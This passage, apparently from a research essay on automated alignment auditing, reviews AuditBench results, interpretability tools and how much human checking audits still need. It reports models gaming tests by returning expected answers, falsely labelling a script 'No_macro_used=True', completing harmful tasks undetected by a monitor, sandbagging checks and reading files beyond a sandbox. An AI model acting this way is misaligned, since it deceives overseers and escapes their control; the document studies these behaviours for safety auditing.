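On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations with the stronger protection, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools made the agent worse. It's unclear which targets most resemble a real model with an accidental fault. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs may leave traces that make a model easier to audit than a real one.

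Some planted behaviors may also be too weak for an agent to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench targets built on a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. Only seven showed their planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than the original model. The success rates above all come from the Llama versions, which Sheshadri and colleagues found to show their behaviors more strongly than the original Llama does.

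Even with a success rate of 58 percent, people would have a lot of checking to do. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, and the researchers had an answer key. Without one, a person would have to check each guess. The agent makes about 28 guesses per correct one with chat alone, and about 17 with the best tool. If each guess took fifteen minutes to check, a person would spend about seven hours per correct guess in the first case and just over four in the second. Some of the other guesses might describe real quirks of the original Llama model, so not all of that time would be wasted.

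### How summaries changed the agent's behavior

The agent did worse when it could read summaries of earlier conversations with the target, even though it could still chat with the target. The summaries came from Petri, an open-source auditing agent that holds long conversations based on short scenario descriptions. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 standard scenarios three times on each target and kept the 50 transcripts that a judge model rated most concerning or bizarre. Their agent could read a summary of each transcript and open the full text.

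The overall drop from 35.5 to 30.9 percent combines larger changes in both directions. With the summaries, the agent found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

Most of Petri's standard scenarios test whether a model will commit sabotage when the stakes are high. They had little to do with many of the planted behaviors, but the agent still relied on them. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never considered otherwise.

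The agent in AuditBench could have found many of the behaviors by asking a few more questions, but it followed the summaries to other subjects. In Anthropic's blind audit, by contrast, the overall report left out the sabotage. People in the apartment-price experiments corrected a model's mistakes better when they wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model's. An agent might likewise do better if it investigated before reading the summaries, though AuditBench did not test this.

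### Why agents miss what their tools reveal

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave the tools' output directly to a model and asked it to guess the behavior or judge whether the output contained strong evidence. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

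Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without a helper, the agent never tried it. Some document-trained targets had behaviors that the helper version reliably revealed. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it found those behaviors in only about 15 percent of runs. The agent also often used prefilling badly, making the target begin with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. The researchers say in their earlier account of the work that agents often called a useful tool only 5 to 10 times before going back to ordinary conversation.

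Agents also spend time on false leads from noisy tools. Under honesty steering, targets often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating the difference between the steered and normal answers. On document-trained targets with the weaker protection, honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 points and the Petri summaries by 5.

Agents may fail to form the right hypothesis even when they have good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. An SAE revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for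 flattery.

More time would help with some of these problems more than others. An agent that underuses a tool could use it more with a larger budget, but a helper model increased tool use without one. Extra time spent on a false lead is wasted. If the agent has misunderstood the crucial evidence, more reading may not help, though a second agent might interpret the evidence correctly.

### An agent that stopped early

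If attention were the limit for these agents, they should use all the time they have. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace measured how much of its budget an agent used. They had trained models to give biased answers to medical questions. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, some chose aggressive treatments for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients.

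The agent saw ten of a target's answers and then had 15 turns to investigate. It could send prompts, write its own medical cases and, in some versions of the test, use interpretability tools. A judge model scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The test covered 163 targets, with three runs on each.

The instructions encouraged the agent to use most or all of its 15 turns, but in the black-box version it used an average of only 3.4. No black-box run used all 15, so the turn limit did not constrain the agent.

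| Planted bias | Average turns used in the black-box version | Biased answers whose written reasoning used the bias | How easily the agent found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.1 | 79% | Most easily |
| Gender | 3.3 | 44% | In between |
| Age | 4.1 | 9% | Least easily |

The agent took slightly more turns on the age bias but still scored lowest on it. Extra turns may still help, because the hardest bias would naturally take more turns and still produce lower scores. A better test would make agents investigate the same target for different lengths of time, which might show that an agent forced to continue finds more.

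The black-box scores depended strongly on how often the target mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). When a target rarely mentioned it, the agent needed to come up with the idea of comparing otherwise identical patients of different ages. It had enough turns to make this comparison, but often didn't come up with it or stopped before running it.

An agent can spend its whole budget on the wrong theory. In one example, an agent with black-box access partly identified a target's age bias, scoring 3.11 on average, but it scored 1 in every run with honesty steering. One steered answer invented a lithium prescription, and the agent suspected that the target associated lithium with bipolar disorder. It spent the entire budget of one run on this theory and did not test whether the patient's age mattered in any of these runs.

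Interpretability tools could also help. For one target with the race bias, the score rose from 3.44 to 4.44 when the agent could see which words the target's activations pointed toward. Words such as "Asians", "dosage" and "minimal" helped it identify the bias as underdosing. With black-box access alone, it had reported only that the target made unsound or dangerous decisions.

AuditBench's agent could not stop early, because the software kept prompting it to continue until it had written 25,000 tokens. It still neglected useful tools. In both studies, the agents seem to have been limited more by their choice of what to investigate than by time. The human auditors in the sandbagging game, by contrast, had chosen an effective experiment but ran out of time to set it up for the task that mattered.

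### Stronger auditors

Many of these figures come from auditor models that were small or are now old.

| Result | Auditor model |
|---|---|
| 13 percent success alone and 42 percent pooled | An agent from July 2025 |
| 12 to 15 percent success with an NLA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model |
| All AuditBench success rates above | Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model |
| 3.4 of 15 turns used | Gemma 4 31B, a small open model |

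A stronger auditor might ask better questions, ignore more false leads and recognize evidence that Haiku 4.5 misread. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that agents may need helper models less as they improve. Wang and colleagues tried five open models and chose Gemma partly because its scores were closest to GPT-5's. However, they compared the models on only three targets and did not examine how many turns each one used.

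*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tested much stronger agents on a different task. Its automated system, CHIVE, looks for odd behavior in models' answers to ordinary prompts and investigates the causes. For example, it found that in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. When an agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

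The researchers then showed other agents a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior. Some agents could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of these tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, and the results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Having Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either. A weak auditor is therefore probably not the only reason interpretability tools often fail to help agents.

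The agents paid attention to the tools, but the output led them to the right answer only about as often as it misled them or left out what they needed. The output usually described both the part of the prompt under study and the behavior, but seldom presented one as the cause of the other. For edits that changed the behavior, the NLA's text stated the cause explicitly only 0.6 percent of the time.

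This result is compatible with the success of NLAs in the auditing game. The agents in the prediction test already knew which behavior and which edit to consider, so they didn't need a tool to suggest where to look. They also couldn't run their own experiments, and the behaviors had arisen naturally. Researchers have yet to publish a test of a comparably strong agent on all of AuditBench. Such a test would show more directly how much AuditBench's results depend on Haiku 4.5.

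New tools have improved results with the AuditBench agent. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes small additions to a model, trained to make it report behaviors it has learned. In the paper's comparison, the agent succeeded 59 percent of the time with one of these adapters, 53 percent with the next-best tool, and 44 percent with the best white-box tool. The lead may be smaller than it looks, because in the revised AuditBench results the agent succeeded 58 percent of the time using text completion with a helper model.

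Agents that can run experiments are already cheap to use. A CHIVE investigation includes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2, so 1,000 investigations would cost about $1,000 to $2,000. But the researchers expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, so anyone relying on one should first check the experiments behind it.

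## The checking that people still do

An auditing agent can question a model, read its internals and write a report without help, but a person still has to check the report before anyone acts on it. People calibrate the AI graders that score the results, confirm findings by a second method, judge how serious they are, and decide whether to release the model.

### Calibrating the graders

Auditors often give the scoring to a language model. To check this grader, they score a small sample by hand and compare.

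Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked two automated graders by hand. For the auditing game with the reward-model biases, two of them graded 22 of the agents' reports and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They then used the final instructions to grade every run. The second grader judged whether an NLA explanation showed that the model recognized it was being tested. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97 percent agreement with this grader. The hard part was separating text that refers to a test from text that only describes the task. For example, "this is a safety evaluation context" counted as recognition, but a remark about an Indian chemistry exam format did not.

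Checks like these take little time. A 375-word explanation takes about a minute and a half to read, so one person could read all 186 in under five hours. The 22 reports would take five and a half hours at fifteen minutes each.

The sample of 186 shows that the grader and the researchers understood the category in much the same way. They disagreed on about six explanations, which puts the true rate of agreement between roughly 93 and 99 percent. But high agreement is easy to reach when one answer is much more common than the other. If only 3 percent of explanations showed recognition of a test, a grader that always answered "no" would also agree with people 97 percent of the time. A common correction is

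κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If the grader and the researchers each flagged half of the explanations, 97 percent agreement would give a κ of 0.94. If each flagged 5 percent, it would give only 0.68.

The grader's agreement with people on the 22 reports is limited evidence of its accuracy, because the researchers tuned the grader on those reports. Even if it had matched people on 22 new reports, its true error rate could still be as high as 13 percent. An error rate that high would matter because agents with an NLA won only 12 to 15 percent of the time. Agents without one won less than 3 percent of the time, so the grader can't have wrongly passed many of their reports. But those reports contained no NLA text, so they don't show whether the grader was too lenient with reports that did.

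Small samples are least informative about rare errors. The 50 ordinary coding transcripts were a better check on false alarms than the hand-graded sample. They supplied 2,500 explanations, but someone had to look closely at only the two transcripts that the grader flagged, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

There is no equally quick check for misses. If nine of the 186 explanations had shown recognition and the grader had caught all nine, its recall could still plausibly be as low as about 70 percent. To show that a grader errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 explanations, someone would have to read about 3,000 without finding an error, which would take 75 hours.

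Calibration can also take many rounds. CHIVE, the automated system that looks for odd behavior and investigates its causes, has a screening step that selects behavior worth investigating. *Would this change your answer?* reports that this step took more manual effort than any other part of the system. At first it picked uninteresting cases that were too similar. The researchers repeatedly read what it flagged and revised its instructions and examples, ending up with 185 examples.

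### One finding from hypothesis to confirmation

In the rigged calculator case, AI tools produced the first evidence and people decided what to test. Automated tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. For example, it reported 491 when the tool had returned 492. The model had been told that the user could not see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately. It could have been deliberately deceiving the user, or it could have trusted its own arithmetic over the tool's.

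The NLA's text suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool, then referred back to that number when it wrote the answer. Because NLAs often invent details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with an attribution graph. The graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. Both this early result and the tool's 492 influenced the final answer, but the early result did so more strongly.

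The graph therefore supports the account of where 491 came from. It doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the conflict. The conclusion that the model had not planned to deceive still depends on the NLA alone. Another test would be to give the model sums too hard to do without the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should then report the tool's number more often.

Some checks take much less work than a graph. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the researchers replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne". The model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" could not have been the whole cause.

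The NLA may not have been necessary to guess the right cause. *Would this change your answer?* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 read only a description of the model's behavior and listed five possible causes. Each did this ten times, and both put the published cause of the calculator case first every time. Across four cases from the NLA research, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

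The researchers expect that a leading model could explain most unexpected behaviors approximately correctly within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, finding a plausible cause takes little effort, and most of the work is ruling out the others. A person who spent 15 minutes on each guess would need 2.5 to 25 hours to check them all.

For some findings, no second method can settle the matter. Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the NLA's readings changed as they should:

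- The NLA reported recognition more often on tests than on ordinary conversations.
- On six evaluations, its readings rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations toward recognizing a test and fell when they pushed the other way.
- On eleven evaluations, its readings fell or stayed the same when Claude rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

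People spot-checked the rewritten prompts to make sure the tasks had not changed. These results support using the NLA to compare one evaluation with another. They don't establish that a reading of 20 percent means the model believed it was in a test 20 percent of the time.

### Claims that people can test

One way to reduce review time is to train AI systems to produce claims that are easy to check. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting what happens when someone changes them. People must also be able to access what the assistant learns. In one version, the first half of the assistant reduces the model's activations to a short list of concepts, and the second half answers questions using only that list.

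The post suggests asking such assistants for claims that people can test. People can check "switching off these neurons will stop the flattery" with one experiment, but they could spend days on "the model wants approval" and still be uncertain. The post also suggests rewarding an assistant for how well people perform after reading its answers, with another language model standing in for the people. A stand-in would be hard to avoid, since a million human judgments at a minute each would take almost 17,000 hours.

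The main objection is that an assistant could learn to be convincing instead of correct. Whether it does depends on how it is rewarded. If readers have to predict the result of an experiment, a convincing but false explanation will make their predictions worse and lower the reward. The same explanation may raise the reward if readers only say whether they found it helpful. Rewarding accurate predictions is therefore safer, but auditors need it most when they are looking for an unknown fault, and then they often have no experimental result to score predictions against.

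The stand-in may also react differently from an expert. *Would this change your answer?* reports an experiment in which models learned to explain their own behavior and other models used the explanations to make predictions. The explanations helped weak readers but made strong readers less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The models had not been rewarded for helping a reader, so the experiment did not test the proposal, but it suggests that an assistant trained to help a weak stand-in could mislead the expert.

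### Explicit hypotheses and expert oversight

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026) sets out a research agenda at the University of Oxford that gives human experts a larger role. An expert asks why a model gave an answer, and an AI agent proposes several explanations and runs experiments to choose between them. Suppose one neuron is active when a medical model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old. The neuron might respond to age or to risk in general. The agent would test it on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few, then discard the explanation that fails.

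The expert receives the result in medical terms and decides whether the model's reasoning suits the patient. Barez would judge explanations mainly by the share of planted errors that experts catch when using them, compared with the share they catch with no explanation or with the model's own stated reasoning. Barez would also measure how quickly experts find errors and how often they reject correct answers. An explanation that persuades an expert to trust a wrong answer counts as a failure. None of the user studies of language-model tools described earlier used such a demanding test.

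The agenda proposes these studies but has no results yet. It also depends on experts, who Barez acknowledges may be scarce, expensive or in disagreement. Even measuring the benefit would take a lot of their time. To reliably detect an increase from 40 to 50 percent in the share of errors caught, a study would need about 385 independent judgments with the explanations and as many without. At fifteen minutes each, that is over 190 hours.

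Alignment audits may also have no equivalent of a doctor who knows the patient and can recognize that an assumption about age is wrong. Nobody has comparable independent knowledge of whether a model has a hidden loyalty.

Barez also warns that an explanation can be compelling but miss the real mechanism. The proposed safeguard is to change the part of the model that the explanation identifies and see whether the model's behavior changes as predicted. If it does, the explanation has probably captured something real. If it doesn't, the explanation may still be partly right, because the model may have a second way of producing the same behavior.

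### Scoring explanations by what they predict

*Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, avoids asking people whether an explanation seems right. Instead, it uses the prediction test described earlier, which has three steps:

1. An AI investigator edits a prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs in 30 responses to each version.
2. The researchers turn each edit into a claim that it changes the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 points and false if it changed by 15 or less, and discard the cases in between.
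3. Another model reads the original transcript, with or without an interpretability tool, and estimates the probability that the claim is true.

The value of the tool is then

uplift = AUROC with the tool − AUROC without it

where AUROC again measures how well the reader tells true claims from false ones. For Gemma 3 27B, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers kept 1,294 of these after balancing true and false claims and removing those with vague causes, results that did not repeat, or edits that changed more than one thing.

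| Model making the predictions | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The NLA made almost no overall difference to two of the models but made Gemini much worse. With the NLA, Opus also predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that made no difference but fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that did.

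In an earlier run, the NLA's text suggested a believable but wrong explanation. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. The NLA's text described listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen the channel for its fame. But Gemma had copied "xqc" from the prompt, where it was the default value for a different tool. When the researchers changed the default, the behavior disappeared. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned toward the right answer.

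This method saves people a lot of time. One evaluation run cost about $3,300 and produced at least 1,700 investigations that passed an AI judge's check. A person spending fifteen minutes on each would need at least 425 hours.

The main objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment and doesn't need an explanation to predict its result. Interpretability is most useful when no simple edit can give the answer, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved differently because it suspected a test but didn't say so. They argue that the easier cases can still show which tools to trust. That argument seems more convincing for tools that fail than for tools that succeed, because a tool could do well on prompt edits and still be wrong about hidden motives. The test also covers only behavior that occurs in at least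 30 percent of responses, so it leaves out the rare misbehavior that is hardest for auditors to catch.

### Auditors that share the target's blind spots

In all three proposals, AI systems do much of the checking. If the auditor and the target are similar models, the auditor may fail to recognize the target's faults. Adding a second AI grader may then help less than expected. If two graders each miss a share m of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

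m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

If two graders each miss 20 percent of faults and their misses are independent (correlation ρ = 0), only 4 percent of faults get past both. If ρ is 0.5, 12 percent do. If they always miss the same faults (ρ = 1), the second grader catches nothing that the first missed, and the figure stays at 20 percent.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes a test for a related problem, favoritism. Claude graded transcripts of unacceptable behavior after being told that either Claude or another company's model had written them. Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude was the author. This bias is small, but the test can't detect faults that Claude overlooks no matter who it thinks wrote the transcript, because both scores would be equally wrong.

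Another test in the card gives more reason for concern. Mythos 5.1 had to complete an ordinary computer task and a harmful one without alerting a monitor. The monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, could read everything Mythos 5.1 did and wrote. With extended thinking off and the most effective instructions the researchers found, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts and did so undetected in about 22 percent, so the monitor missed roughly two in five of the completed attacks. Opus 4.8 was the only monitor, so the result doesn't show whether a model from another company would have caught more.

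Shared blind spots are especially hard to notice when a grader finds nothing. Anthropic had a model check for sandbagging in 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and none scored above 1 out of 10. Only one scored above 2 for strange behavior, and it contained gibberish. This left people with almost nothing to read, but the result depends on how well the grader can detect these behaviors.

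Using models from several companies may help. It did in the prediction test, where using three different models made it less likely that the result was specific to Claude. But these models learn from much of the same text and may share some blind spots. People's blind spots are probably less like Claude's.

### From findings to a release decision

In Anthropic's September audit, a Claude-based investigator used an NLA to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. People reviewed the patterns that Claude found in the results. Anthropic does not say how many transcripts, patterns or hours this involved.

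The only figure given for human time is "many person-days" for the whole assessment, which included reading hundreds of transcripts. At five minutes each, 300 transcripts would take 25 hours to read, or about three person-days. Long agent transcripts would take longer, but much of the total may have gone into designing tests and following up on findings.

The patterns included leaving out a warning the model considered important, and taking an unauthorized action while believing the situation was fake. The investigation rated each behavior on a five-point scale for how much the NLA's text revealed about the model's motives. The scale didn't measure harm, so people still had to judge how serious each behavior was. Omitting a warning, for example, could be trivial or dangerous, depending on the warning.

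Severity can also depend on a motive that is hard to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Anyone can check those facts by reading the script. The more serious claim, that the model did this to mislead a grader, comes from the NLA. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that interpretability analyses indicated Mythos 5 knew its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. *Would this change your answer?* notes that system cards usually hedge such findings because no one can verify them.

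Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns in the September review indicated a significant misalignment concern and noted that they were consistent with earlier models. That consistency is reassuring only if earlier audits caught the problems that mattered. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found it reading files beyond its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The partner investigated and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

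Anthropic also uses external testers' results in its launch decisions, including this one. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which outside evaluators caught and its own evaluations missed. The card also acknowledges thin coverage of situations with several agents. Spending more time on the existing transcripts would not have filled that gap.
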